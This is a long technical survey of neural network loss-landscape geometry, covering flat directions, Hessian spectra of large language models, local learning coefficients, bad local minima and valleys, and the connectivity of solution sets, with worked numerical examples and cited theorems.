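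The figure for the Gauss–Newton matrix was 95.2%. Rescaling, whose paths are curved, probably explains most of the gap. About 91% of the Hessian eigenvectors had eigenvalues within 10⁻⁴ of zero, and a typical move in these directions kept the output change below 0.001 up to a distance of 0.5. The corresponding distance was 1 in the flat subspace and 0.003 in random directions.

### Limits of these measurements

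Most of the experiments used small networks trained on handwritten digits, for hundreds of epochs without weight decay. Much of the flatness came from ReLU units that had become silent, and other activation functions leave less of it. In one comparison of networks with 64 units per layer, the ReLU network had 3,221 directions in which the outputs were constant to first order, and the leaky ReLU network had 1,211.

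GELU is a smooth version of ReLU that never becomes exactly linear. Lanzillotta and Hofmann could not identify any exact flat subspace for it, but they found an approximate one in the third layer. Every sampled direction in it stayed within the tolerance up to a distance of 1, but all of them had exceeded it by the time the distance reached 10.

The counts also depend on a numerical cutoff, because a direction counts as free if the corresponding singular value of the Jacobian is below one billionth of the largest. For the 14,696 free directions in the third layer, the singular values on either side of the cutoff differed by a factor of only 2.1, so this count could change with a different cutoff. But making the cutoff 1,000 times stricter changed none of the percentages in the width table by more than one percentage point.

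In larger networks, the method finds only a small part of the flat directions. It found 6,190 exact flat directions among about 4.8 million parameters in the final layers of a vision transformer. In a ResNet-50, a convolutional network for images, it found 10,171 in one layer, all from five rarely active channels. It found none in the other nine layers examined. Counting alone guarantees about 1.9 million free directions in that ResNet layer for the 10,000 images used. The real totals are unknown because the layers' Jacobians were too large to factorise.

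### Hessian spectra of language models

Language models train on far more tokens than they have hidden units, and often more than they have parameters, so the theorems that guarantee null vectors or P − NK flat directions don't apply to them, and their flatness has to be measured.

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so researchers never write it out. Instead, they multiply it by a vector u using two gradients:

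Hu ≈ (∇L(θ + εu) − ∇L(θ − εu)) / 2ε

The Lanczos method starts from a random vector and repeats this multiplication. It returns one representative eigenvalue per step, with a weight for how common eigenvalues of similar size are. The difference formula is approximate. In Example B at (1, 1), the flat direction (1, −1) has zero curvature, but the formula gives 2ε², or 0.0002 when ε is 0.01.

*HessFormer* (2025) applied this method to a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, but for only ten steps, because rounding errors then produced spurious copies of eigenvalues. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied it to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, also for ten steps. The ten representative values this produces can reveal the extremes of the spectrum, but they cannot determine how many of the 120 billion eigenvalues are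 zero.

Some of the eigenvalues were large and negative, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on the test text, which came from Wikipedia. Granziol and Juarev call this spectrum only indicative, because they don't know which data OpenAI trained the model on.

Their tests on smaller models show that the results are sensitive to the method. For a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, clear outliers appeared only when ε was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With much smaller or larger values, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Using 30 times as much text barely changed the result, so the amount of data was not the main source of error.

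They also checked whether each layer's curvature can be studied separately. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, leaving out the interactions between layers produced an error about as large as the quantity being estimated. In such a model, listing each layer's flat directions would not be enough to determine which of them can be combined.

### The local learning coefficient

Counting zero eigenvalues classifies each direction as either flat or not. Singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models whose parameters the data do not uniquely determine, uses a finer measure called the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε falls, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor.

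For a single parameter t, limited to values between −1 and 1, the volume is the length of the interval on which the loss is below ε:

| Loss | Length at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Length at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| t² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | ½ |
| t⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | ¼ |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that the learning coefficient λ is P/2 when the loss rises quadratically in all P parameter directions. Each exactly flat direction lowers λ by ½. If the rank of the Jacobian is constant near a solution, λ is half that rank, which is also half the number of non-zero eigenvalues. λ differs from half the number of non-zero eigenvalues where the rank changes.

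The earlier network of squaring units, with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and a two-unit target, has 1,000 parameter directions at a solution. Of these, 17 are tangent to the solution set, another 784 also have zero curvature, and the remaining 199 have positive curvature. The loss grows as the fourth power along the 784 directions, so λ = 199/2 + 784/4 = 295.5, whereas half the number of non-zero eigenvalues is only 99.5. Counting zero eigenvalues would treat 801 directions as equally free, although the data partly constrain 784 of them.

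Example B with target 0 has loss (vw)². Both eigenvalues are zero at the origin, but λ is still ½ there, because most nearby low-loss settings lie close to one of the two axes. In the square where v and w are between −1 and 1, the area with loss below ε is about 0.22 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.0041 at ε = 10⁻⁸. The area shrinks 55-fold rather than 100-fold because of the logarithmic factor.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) emphasises that the coefficient λ doesn't change under a smooth, invertible change of parameters. Such a change can alter the size of an eigenvalue. In Example B with target 1, the non-zero eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01), but λ is ½ at both points.

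### Estimating the coefficient

Researchers can't measure these volumes directly in a large network, so they sample parameter settings near the trained weights θ*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual estimate as

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at θ*),

where n is the number of samples and the probability of drawing a setting θ is proportional to exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²). Here L is the average loss per sample, β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ keeps it close to the trained weights. If nβ is large, a direction with quadratic loss raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), one with fourth-power loss by 1/(4nβ), and a flat one by nothing. Multiplying by nβ gives the contributions ½, ¼ and 0.

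Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that at finite settings, if the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · cμ/(1 + cμ) to the estimate. Here c is larger when the sampling favours low loss more strongly and smaller when the sampling stays closer to the trained weights. With c = 10,000, curvatures of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001 contribute 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005. So the estimate is a count of curved directions with a soft threshold at 1/c. An estimate at a single setting can't distinguish a quadratic direction with curvature near the threshold from a fourth-power direction.

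The sampling can also go wrong. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that the standard sampling method can return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning, whereas a version that adapts its step size to each parameter makes such failures visible. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that sampling with the usual settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A γ large enough to prevent this made the result depend on γ alone. Many published estimates for large models may therefore describe the loss well outside the region where the network behaves the same way.

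According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train most networks.

### Measurements on a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues measured local geometry in Pythia-1B at 154 points during training. They changed one of its 128 attention heads or 16 feedforward blocks at a time and tested the model on predicting the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. Their loss measures how far the changed model's predictions differ from the unchanged model's, so the trained weights are an exact minimum. The Hessian there, which they call the Fisher information matrix, therefore has no negative eigenvalues.

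The predictions tolerated fairly large random changes to the weights. Ji and colleagues changed every weight of a component at random by about a tenth of its typical size, and repeated this 256 times for each of 33 components at each training point. They counted the predictions as preserved if the average difference, the accuracy and several other measures stayed within fixed limits. For 88.5% of the pairings of component and training point, all 256 changes preserved the predictions. With changes of a fifth of the typical size, the share fell to 52%.

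The eigenvalues formed a continuous range, with no gap between those near zero and the rest. Lowering the curvature threshold 100-fold, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, raised the estimated number of constrained directions about 16-fold. Any estimate of the share of this model's directions that are flat would therefore depend on the threshold, and the power-law spectra of smaller networks suggest the same.

Within the region where predictions were preserved, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. For changes of 2.5% of the typical weight size, curvature alone predicted the average loss to within 0.04%. Fourth-power terms changed the estimated coefficient by a similarly small amount, so at these distances it added little information to the eigenvalues, although in the squaring network it would differ greatly from half the number of non-zero eigenvalues.

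The total curvature of a typical component fell by a factor of 9.4 during training, then rose again near the end. At the final point, the estimated coefficient was higher for components whose removal changed the predictions most, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in ordinary text, the correlation was only 0.16. The bracket strings impose far fewer constraints than the training text does, which limits what they can show about flatness in the whole model. A weight that can move freely without affecting bracket matching may still be needed for other text.

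## Bad local minima and bad valleys in wide networks

Gradient descent stops at points where the gradient is zero, called critical points. Some of these are local minima, where no small move lowers the loss. Others are saddle points, where some small moves lower the loss and others raise it. A local minimum is bad if another parameter setting has a lower loss. In 1995 Yu and Chen claimed to prove that a network with as many hidden units as training samples has no bad local minima. The proof has a gap and the result is false, but part of the argument is correct and gives a weaker guarantee.

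### The claim and the gap in its proof

Yu and Chen (1995), in *On the Local Minima Free Condition of Back-Propagation Learning*, considered one hidden layer of sigmoid units, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with one output and squared loss. They assumed that m ≥ N and that at least one input coordinate takes a different value on every sample. The argument has three steps:

1. If the feature matrix Φ has rank N, some choice of outgoing weights fits every target exactly. Along the straight line from the current outgoing weights to that choice, the loss falls steadily to zero.
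2. If Φ has a lower rank, an arbitrarily small change to the incoming weights raises it to N. The settings with lower rank have zero total volume.
3. Every point therefore has neighbours, as close as one likes, from which a strictly decreasing path leads to zero loss.

Yu and Chen concluded that no point can be a bad local minimum. The first three steps are sound, but the conclusion does not follow. A local minimum only needs a loss no higher than that of the points close to it. The neighbour may have a higher loss than the original point, and the path from it may fall below the original loss only after a long distance.

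Sun and colleagues illustrate the gap with one hidden unit and one sample. The loss is (1 − vφ(w))², with the activation φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, which is zero at z = 1 and negative everywhere else. At (v, w) = (1, 1) the unit outputs zero, so the loss is 1. As long as v stays positive, any change to w makes the network's output negative and so further from the target of 1, which makes (1, 1) a bad local minimum.

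But v is free at this point, because the unit outputs zero:

| v | w | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | ¼ | 0.5625 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Once v is negative, moving w away from 1 lowers the loss. The nearby path implied by Yu and Chen's argument also exists. Moving w to 1.1 raises the loss to 1.0025. Lowering v from there reduces the loss continuously, returning it to 1 at v = 0 and bringing it to zero at v = −800.

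A bad valley is a connected piece of a sublevel set from which the loss cannot approach its lowest value without first rising. It is a stronger obstacle than a bad local minimum. The point (1, 1) is not in a bad valley, because the loss never rises along the path in the table. Gradient descent can still get stuck there. Starting from (1, 1.1) with small steps, it moves w back towards 1 about 20 times as fast as it lowers v, and ends near (0.9975, 1) with a loss of 1.

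### Counterexamples at any width

The activation in this example is unusual, and Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, first expected ordinary activations to behave better. They proved that, with one unit and one sample whose target is not zero, bad local minima exist exactly when the activation has a local minimum or maximum at which its value is zero. ReLU does, since it is zero for all negative inputs, but strictly increasing activations do not. They also ruled out bad local minima for two samples and at least two units, if the activation is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), is nonzero at zero, and has a nonzero slope everywhere. Their proof did not work for three samples, and they found counterexamples instead.

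In a small example of their construction, the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 0, 3 and 0, and the network has any number of sigmoid units. Every incoming weight is 0 and every bias is −1, so each unit outputs 0.269 on every sample. If the outgoing weights are positive and add up to 3.72, the network outputs 1 on all three samples, and the loss is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

If a small change to the parameters turns the outputs into f(−1), f(0) and f(1), the loss changes by the sum of the squared output changes plus

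2·(f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1)).

The sigmoid curves upwards wherever its input is negative, so each unit's average output at −1 and 1 is at least its output at 0. The outgoing weights are positive, so the same holds for the whole network, and the expression cannot be negative. The loss therefore cannot fall until some outgoing weight becomes negative or some weighted sum becomes positive, however many units the network has.

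Three units are enough to fit the targets, and the network can reach that fit without the loss ever rising. All the units are identical, so the first one can take over all the outgoing weight without changing any output. The others then have zero outgoing weight, so their incoming weights and biases are freely movable. Two of them can be given bias 3 and incoming weights 6 and −6. Moving the three outgoing weights in a straight line from (3.72, 0, 0) to about (−13.62, 3.50, 3.50) then moves the outputs in a straight line from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 3, 0), and the loss falls from 6 to 0.

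Ding and colleagues prove a general version for networks of any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two units. For all inputs outside a set of zero volume, some targets produce a bad local minimum if:

- there are at least three samples, and N is greater than d²/2 + 3d/2, where d is the number of inputs;
- at some point, the activation, its slope and its curvature are all non-zero.

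With ten inputs, the first condition requires at least 66 samples. The baseline digit network has 256 inputs and 60,000 images, more than the 33,152 that its input size requires. The CIFAR-10 network with 512 hidden units has 2,352 inputs, so it would need more than 2.7 million images. Its training set has 50,000, so the theorem does not cover it.

The theorem also requires special targets. If the last target in the small example changes from 0 to 0.1, the best constant output no longer has zero gradient, because the errors now have a slight slope that the incoming weights can reduce. For given inputs, the targets that meet this requirement form a set of zero volume, so real labels would almost never match them exactly.

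Ding and colleagues removed this restriction for one hidden layer of sigmoid units with one input, one output and at least six samples. They first find a bad local minimum of a network with a single unit, chosen so that every nearby point is strictly worse. Such a minimum persists under small changes to the data. They then split the unit into m copies and divide its outgoing weight among them, which gives a bad local minimum of the wide network. This construction works for a set of targets with positive volume.

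With activations that have a linear piece, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, wide networks have bad local minima on almost any data. Take samples at 1, 2 and 3 with targets 1, 3 and 2, which two ReLU units can fit exactly. If every unit is active on all three samples, the network computes a straight line, and the best line gives outputs 1½, 2 and 2½, with a loss of 1½. Small changes to the weights keep every unit active, so the outputs stay on a line and the loss cannot fall. Ding and colleagues prove that such minima exist at any depth if each hidden layer has more than d units, where d is the number of inputs, and there are more than d + 1 samples in general position.

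Bad minima can exist only where the Jacobian J has linearly dependent rows. The gradient is 2Jᵀr, where r is the vector of errors. If the NK rows of J are linearly independent, the gradient can only be zero when r is zero, so every critical point with a full-rank Jacobian is a solution, as Sun and colleagues point out. In the sigmoid example, J has rank 2 instead of 3 because all the incoming weights are zero.

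### What enough width does rule out

Wide networks can have bad local minima, but under mild conditions they have no bad valleys. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) proves this for one hidden layer with m ≥ N, any continuous activation and any convex loss, such as squared loss or cross-entropy. From every starting point, there is a path to the lowest loss along which the loss never rises. The sigmoid example works the same way. We can free some units without changing the outputs, use them to raise the rank of Φ, then move the outgoing weights to lower the loss.

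Sun and colleagues give a version for deep networks whose last hidden layer has at least N units. The activation must be strictly monotonic, take every real value, and not equal a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself. Solutions can be disconnected even when there is no bad valley, as in Example B, where they form two separate branches.

In *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, Li, Ding and Sun (2020) obtained a weaker result that covers every continuous activation. They define a basin as a closed and bounded set of points where the loss is lower than at every nearby point outside the set. They proved that in deep networks whose last hidden layer has at least N units, every basin contains a global minimum.

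When the activation is suitably smooth, the sound part of Yu and Chen's argument is enough to rule out bad basins. A basin's rim is higher than its interior by some fixed amount. From any point inside, a small change to the weights that raises the loss by less than that amount reaches the start of a strictly decreasing path to the lowest loss. Because the loss only falls along this path, it can't cross the rim, so the best solution must be inside the basin. Li and colleagues then approximate any other continuous activation by smooth ones and prove that a bad basin cannot appear in the limit.

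The result is weaker than it seems when m is greater than N. Φ then has a null vector at every point, and the loss is constant along that direction for an unlimited distance. No bounded set can be lower than everything around it, so there are no basins, good or bad. Rescaling also rules out basins in ReLU networks of any width. The theorem therefore adds something only when m equals N and the activation does not allow rescaling. The result on valleys is more useful, because a bad valley that stretches to infinity is not a basin.

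The number of samples, N, is nevertheless the exact width threshold for ruling out bad basins. Li and colleagues prove that for any N distinct one-dimensional inputs, a network with N − 1 units has a strict bad local minimum for some targets and some activation. They demonstrate the method with a single unit, vσ(wx), with the Swish activation σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). The inputs are 0.1, 2 and 3, and the targets are about −99.95, −1.18 and 6.51. At v = w = 1 the loss is about 10,022, and every small move raises it, but at v = 359 and w = −12.8 the loss is about 44.

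Li and colleagues also prove their result for networks with one wide layer at any depth, if the layers after it never get wider and have monotonic activations. They note that the widest layers of VGG and Inception, two image networks, have about 3 million and 1.3 million units, more than the 1.2 million training images. However, those layers are convolutional, and the theorem is for fully connected networks.

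### When no width is enough

No finite width can satisfy the threshold m ≥ N if the loss is an average over unlimited data, as in studies that draw new random inputs at every step. Venturi and colleagues replace N with the intrinsic dimension, the dimension of the space spanned by all the functions that a single hidden unit can compute. It is at most N on N samples, but on unlimited data it is finite only if the activation is a polynomial.

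For units that square their weighted sums, with ten inputs and no biases, the intrinsic dimension is 10·11/2 = 55, so 55 units are enough to rule out bad valleys for any data distribution. For squared loss with one output, Venturi and colleagues lower this width to 2d + 1, where d is the number of inputs, which gives 21 units here. Linear networks have no bad valleys at any width under squared loss.

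ReLU, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU, ln(1 + e^z)) and the sigmoid have infinite intrinsic dimension. For networks with any of these activations, at least two inputs and any width, Venturi and colleagues construct a data distribution whose squared loss has a bad valley. For any number M, they can choose the distribution so that the valley's lowest point is at least M above the best loss and every path out climbs by at least M. The valley has positive volume, so a random start can land in it. This doesn't contradict the result for finite data, because the distribution is chosen after the width and never consists of m samples or fewer.

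These are worst cases, so they don't show what a typical loss landscape looks like. Venturi and colleagues prove that, for activations such as ReLU and random incoming weights, changing only the outgoing weights can, with high probability, bring the loss close to the best possible value without ever raising it. If the target function is regular enough, the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of units. Bad valleys may still exist, but from a typical start the loss can get low before one blocks further descent.

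Even without bad valleys, gradient descent may not find the path that exists, as the example starting at (1, 1.1) showed. Proofs that it reaches zero loss require much wider layers or special starting weights.

### Lines of critical points from duplicated units

Extra units also create flat regions where the loss is above its minimum. Suppose a narrow network is at a critical point, and one of its units has outgoing weight a. Copying that unit and splitting a between the two copies as γa and (1 − γ)a leaves the network's function unchanged for every γ. Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that every point on the line traced by varying γ is a critical point of the wider network.

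The gradient with respect to a unit's incoming weights is its outgoing weight a times a vector that depends only on the errors and the incoming weights. At the original critical point this product is zero and a is nonzero, so the vector must be zero. Each copy has the same vector, so the gradient with respect to its incoming weights is zero. The gradient with respect to each copy's outgoing weight is the same as the original unit's, which was also zero.

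The loss landscape of a network contains the critical points of all narrower networks of the same depth, a general rule that Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues (2021) called the embedding principle. Widening a network therefore preserves the smaller network's critical points, but it can turn a local minimum into a saddle point.

Whether it does depends on one matrix. Let rᵢ be the error on sample i, and let x̃ᵢ be the input with a 1 appended. Define

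B = a·(r₁σ″(w·x̃₁)x̃₁x̃₁ᵀ + … + r_Nσ″(w·x̃_N)x̃_Nx̃_Nᵀ).

Now separate the two copies' incoming weights by a small vector δ while keeping their average, weighted by γ and 1 − γ, where it was. To second order, the loss changes by γ(1 − γ)·δᵀBδ. If the narrow network was at a strict local minimum, there are three typical cases:

| Curvatures of B | γ between 0 and 1 | γ outside that range |
|---|---|---|
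| All positive | local minima | saddle points |
| All negative | saddle points | local minima |
| Mixed signs | saddle points | saddle points |

The sigmoid example with targets 0, 3 and 0 is a borderline version of the first case. In its flat region, the hidden units are all copies of a single unit. The points in this region are local minima while all the outgoing weights are positive, and the region ends where one of those weights reaches zero.

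With many inputs, B has many curvatures, so they are less likely to all share a sign. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often training ends on such a plateau. They fitted a function of two inputs with networks of one to five hidden units, from 100 random starts for the smallest network and 1,600 for the largest. They followed the gradient with a precise solver until each run converged. Without biases, 10–30% of runs ended with duplicated units on a plateau of local minima. When they added biases, such plateaus almost disappeared. With several outputs or several layers, a second matrix must also be zero for a plateau to consist of minima, so these plateaus are even rarer.

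### Channels to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues found a different kind of flat region near these lines of saddle points. When they pushed a network slightly off a line, some runs entered a channel where the loss kept falling, but extremely slowly. In these runs, two units' incoming weights moved closer together while their outgoing weights grew towards plus and minus infinity.

Such a pair can compute something that one ordinary unit can't. Take two softplus units with outgoing weights 50 and −50 and incoming weights 1.01 and 0.99. Together they output

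50σ(1.01x) − 50σ(0.99x) ≈ xσ′(x),

because the difference between two nearby values of σ approximates its slope. At x = 2 both sides are about 1.76. In the limit, the pair computes cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x), an ordinary unit plus a linear function multiplied by a gate. For softplus the gate is the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. Engineers build such gated linear units into networks deliberately, but here they arise from two plain units.

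If 2ε is the distance between the two units' incoming weights, the outgoing weights grow as 1/ε, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε², and the slope along the channel is proportional to ε³. Each doubling of the outgoing weights therefore cuts the excess loss to a quarter and the slope to an eighth. Even with a precise solver, Martinelli and colleagues could not get 1/ε beyond a few hundred by training alone. To go further, they repeatedly halved ε and let the other parameters readjust, and the loss kept falling.

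They trained 4,420 small networks with different sizes, depths and target functions. They classified a solution as a channel if the norm of its parameter vector had grown above 1,000 and two units had nearly parallel incoming weights. Channels appeared for every target function and every smooth activation they tried, and were more common when the target was rough. In networks with three hidden layers, channels appeared in all three layers. The final losses were similar to those of ordinary minima, so a channel is not necessarily a worse solution. In one example with two units, the best solution lies at the end of a channel.

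A channel is easy to mistake for a flat minimum. In that example, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the usual training methods, found the entrance but then made almost no progress. The Hessian there has an eigenvalue very close to zero, but the loss is still falling in the corresponding direction. The largest eigenvalue grows along the channel, so the landscape gets steeper in one direction as it gets flatter in another. A small amount of weight decay would keep the outgoing weights finite and hide the channel. Martinelli and colleagues have not established how common channels are in large models, or whether they arise with ReLU.

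### Getting stuck with few or many spare units

Şimşek and colleagues generated targets with a network of four hidden units, then trained networks of width 5 and width 45 to reproduce them, from 50 random starts each. The width-45 networks consistently reached a global minimum, but the width-5 networks did so from only some of the starts. When the target had three hidden layers of four units, networks slightly wider than the target typically failed to reach a global minimum, while much wider ones still succeeded.

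To explain the difference, Şimşek and colleagues counted flat subspaces. A critical point of a network with r units becomes a set of critical subspaces in a network with m units, one for each way of assigning the m units as copies of the r originals, with every original used at least once. There are

G(r, m) = rᵐ − r(r − 1)ᵐ + (r(r − 1)/2)(r − 2)ᵐ − …

such ways. For three originals and five units, this is 243 − 96 + 3 = 150. The solutions also form flat subspaces, but there are more ways to arrange them, because spare units can also cancel each other or have zero outgoing weight. For a four-unit target and five units, there are 240 arrangements in which every unit is a copy and 120 in which one unit has zero outgoing weight, which makes 360.

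The comparison also depends on how many critical points the smaller networks have. Suppose they have, up to the order of the units, one critical point with three units, three with two and three with one. The width-5 network then has 150 + 3·30 + 3·1 = 243 critical subspaces above the lowest loss, about two for every three solution subspaces. Under the same assumption, the width-45 network has fewer than one for every 400,000 solution subspaces.

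When the target is large and the network has few spare units, critical subspaces outnumber solution subspaces. For a 30-unit target and a 31-unit network, each critical point of a 29-unit network produces about 6.6 times as many critical subspaces as there are solution subspaces. This ratio grows with the size of the target if the number of spare units stays fixed, and it grows exponentially with depth.

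These ratios are not probabilities of getting stuck, because all the subspaces have zero volume and the counts ignore how strongly each one attracts nearby points. Şimşek and colleagues proved that a saddle point with a direction of negative curvature still has one after units are copied, so widening a network this way cannot turn it into a local minimum. They left open whether all critical points produced by copying are saddles, and whether wide networks have critical points that copying does not produce. The failed width-5 runs could therefore have ended at a true local minimum, slowed down near a saddle point, or entered a channel.

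## When all the best solutions form one connected set

A network with no bad valleys can still have a disconnected solution set, like the two branches in Example B. Adding enough hidden units can connect such branches.

### One unit and two branches

Suppose a network has one leaky ReLU unit, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1, and a single training sample with input 1 and target 1. We can leave out the bias, because with one sample it would only add to the incoming weight. The output is vσ(w), where w is the incoming weight, v is the outgoing weight and σ is the leaky ReLU. For positive w, the solutions are v = 1/w. For negative w, the unit outputs 0.1w, so the solutions are v = 10/w. These two branches are disconnected, because any path between them crosses w = 0, where the output is 0 and the loss is 1.

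A second unit removes this barrier. The path below starts on the first branch with unit 2 idle and ends on the second branch with unit 2 idle again:

| | w₁ | v₁ | w₂ | v₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Move the outgoing weight to unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Change the sign of w₁ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Move the output back to unit 1 | −1 | −10 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

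The loss is zero between the rows as well. Halfway through the last step, v₁ is −5 and v₂ is ½, so each unit contributes ½. Unit 1 can change sign because unit 2 produces the whole output while it does so.

### Nguyen's theorem

Nguyen proved in 2021 that one unit more than the number of samples is enough in general. If the conditions below hold, every sublevel set is connected, which means that a path joins any two parameter settings with loss at most α, and the loss never exceeds α on the way. The best solutions are themselves a sublevel set, so they form one connected set whenever the lowest loss is attained. The conditions are:

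- The first hidden layer has at least N + 1 units, and no two training inputs are the same.
- The layers after the first get strictly narrower towards the output.
- The activation is strictly monotonic, takes every real value, and is not a weighted sum of shifted copies of itself.
- The loss is a convex function of the outputs, as squared loss and cross-entropy are.

Leaky ReLU satisfies the third condition, but plain ReLU does not, because it is constant for negative inputs and never outputs a negative number. Sigmoid and tanh fail because their outputs are bounded. The abstract of Nguyen's 2019 paper, whose result needed 2N units, and the review by Huang and Deng both describe the earlier theorem as a result for piecewise linear activations. ReLU is piecewise linear, but the theorem's conditions exclude it.

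The proof starts from two settings θ and θ′ with loss at most α. Freeing units and changing their biases raises both first-layer feature matrices to rank N without changing any output. Nguyen then copies the first layer of θ′ into θ one unit at a time, using one free unit to free the next, as described earlier. With at least N + 1 units, each step can start from a unit not yet copied, if the units of θ′ are numbered so that the first N columns of their feature matrix are independent. Only this copying step needs more than N units.

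Once two networks with one hidden layer have the same first-layer weights, a straight line between their outgoing weights connects them. The outputs are linear in the outgoing weights and the loss is convex in the outputs, so the loss along this line never exceeds the larger of its two end values. This argument doesn't require the activation to be monotonic or to take every real value. The proof therefore also works for plain ReLU with a single hidden layer, and the exclusion of ReLU matters only for deeper networks.

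In a deeper network, the first layer's outputs on the N samples are now linearly independent, and we can treat them as the inputs of a smaller network. The 2019 paper shows that we can choose the weights of the smaller network's first layer so that the smaller network produces any outputs we want. To find these weights, we start from the desired outputs and work backwards, undoing each weight matrix and activation. We can undo an activation if it is strictly monotonic and takes every real value, and a weight matrix if it has full rank and leads to a narrower layer. The later layers can then move from their weights in θ to their weights in θ′ while the smaller network's first layer adjusts to keep the outputs fixed.

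The layers have to narrow strictly because the matrices must keep full rank along the path. A path of full-rank matrices joins any two full-rank matrices of the same non-square shape. Full-rank square matrices fall into two groups, those with positive determinants and those with negative ones, and every path between the groups passes through a matrix with determinant zero. With 1,000 samples, the theorem therefore covers hidden layers of 1,001, 50 and 20 units followed by ten outputs, but not hidden layers of 1,001, 50 and 50 units.

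### An example where N units are not enough

The same obstacle can disconnect the solution set of a network with N units. In Example A without unit 3, with two outputs and the targets (1, 0) and (0, 1), the feature matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1) and determinant 1. Swapping the two units gives an equally good solution whose feature matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2) and determinant −1.

Every solution has an invertible feature matrix, but the determinant goes from 1 to −1 on any path between the swapped solutions, so it must be zero somewhere along the way. At that point the two rows of outputs are proportional, and their squared loss against these targets is at least 1. The barrier between the swapped solutions is therefore at least as high as in the one-unit example. With a third unit, the feature matrix is 2-by-3 and has no determinant, and the solutions connect.

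Nguyen proves the general version for a layer of m ≤ N units, assuming a perfect fit and m samples with linearly independent targets. Each target is a list of K numbers, one per output, so m can be at most K. With labels for ten classes, the example therefore covers hidden layers of at most ten units, and with one output it covers only a single unit.

The result shows that no width below N + 1 guarantees connected solutions for every dataset, but many networks with N units may still have them. For instance, the first two units of Example A fit two samples with one output. As shown earlier, unit 1 can change until it fits both targets alone, which leaves unit 2 free. Unit 2 can then become a copy of unit 1 and take over the output. The swapped network has the same path with the roles reversed, so the original and swapped networks are connected with only N units.

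### One extra unit per layer

By contrast, the width that Şimşek and colleagues require does not depend on the number of samples. If a minimal network, the narrowest that reaches zero loss, has a solution that is unique apart from the order of its units, then adding one unit to each layer connects all the reordered copies of that solution.

With two necessary units, A and B, and one spare, three moves swap A and B:

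| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | idle |
| The idle unit becomes A | idle | B | A |
| The idle unit becomes B | B | idle | A |
| The idle unit becomes A | B | A | idle |

Each move keeps the network's function the same throughout, first changing the idle unit's incoming weights to match those of the unit it will replace, then shifting that unit's outgoing weights to the idle unit.

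This explains why the solutions of a three-unit network form 12 flat pieces. Six have an idle unit, one for each ordering of A, B and the idle unit. The other six have two copies of A or two copies of B, with three orderings each. Each piece with an idle unit touches two pieces with duplicates, because the idle unit can become a copy of A or B, and each piece with duplicates touches two with an idle unit. The 12 pieces therefore form a closed ring, and three more moves from the last row of the table lead back to the start. For a target with three hidden layers of four units and a network with five units per layer, the solutions form 360³ (about 47 million) pieces, all connected.

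The uniqueness assumption is strong. A minimal network with four units, two inputs, one output and no biases has 12 weights, so with fewer than 12 samples its solutions usually form curves or surfaces. Uniqueness is plausible when a small network generated the targets and there are plenty of samples. If the minimal network has two solutions that are not reorderings of each other, the theorem shows that the copies of each one are connected, but not that the two groups are connected to each other. ReLU is excluded because rescaling the weights gives each solution a continuum of equivalents. Şimşek and colleagues also cite a finite dataset, constructed by Kuditipudi and others in 2019, on which overparameterised ReLU networks have disconnected global minima.

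### What weight decay does to the set

Weight decay, which most real training uses, removes much of the freedom that these paths rely on.

Adding 0.1(v² + w²) to the loss of Example B gives (1 − vw)² + 0.1(v² + w²). For a given product vw, the penalty is smallest when v and w have the same size, and the best product is 0.9. The two infinite branches shrink to two points, v = w = 0.949 and v = w = −0.949. With two such units, the best solutions have v₁ = w₁, v₂ = w₂ and w₁² + w₂² = 0.9, which is a circle. The second unit still joins the two points, but the set is now a bounded curve instead of the unbounded three-dimensional surface that exists without the penalty.

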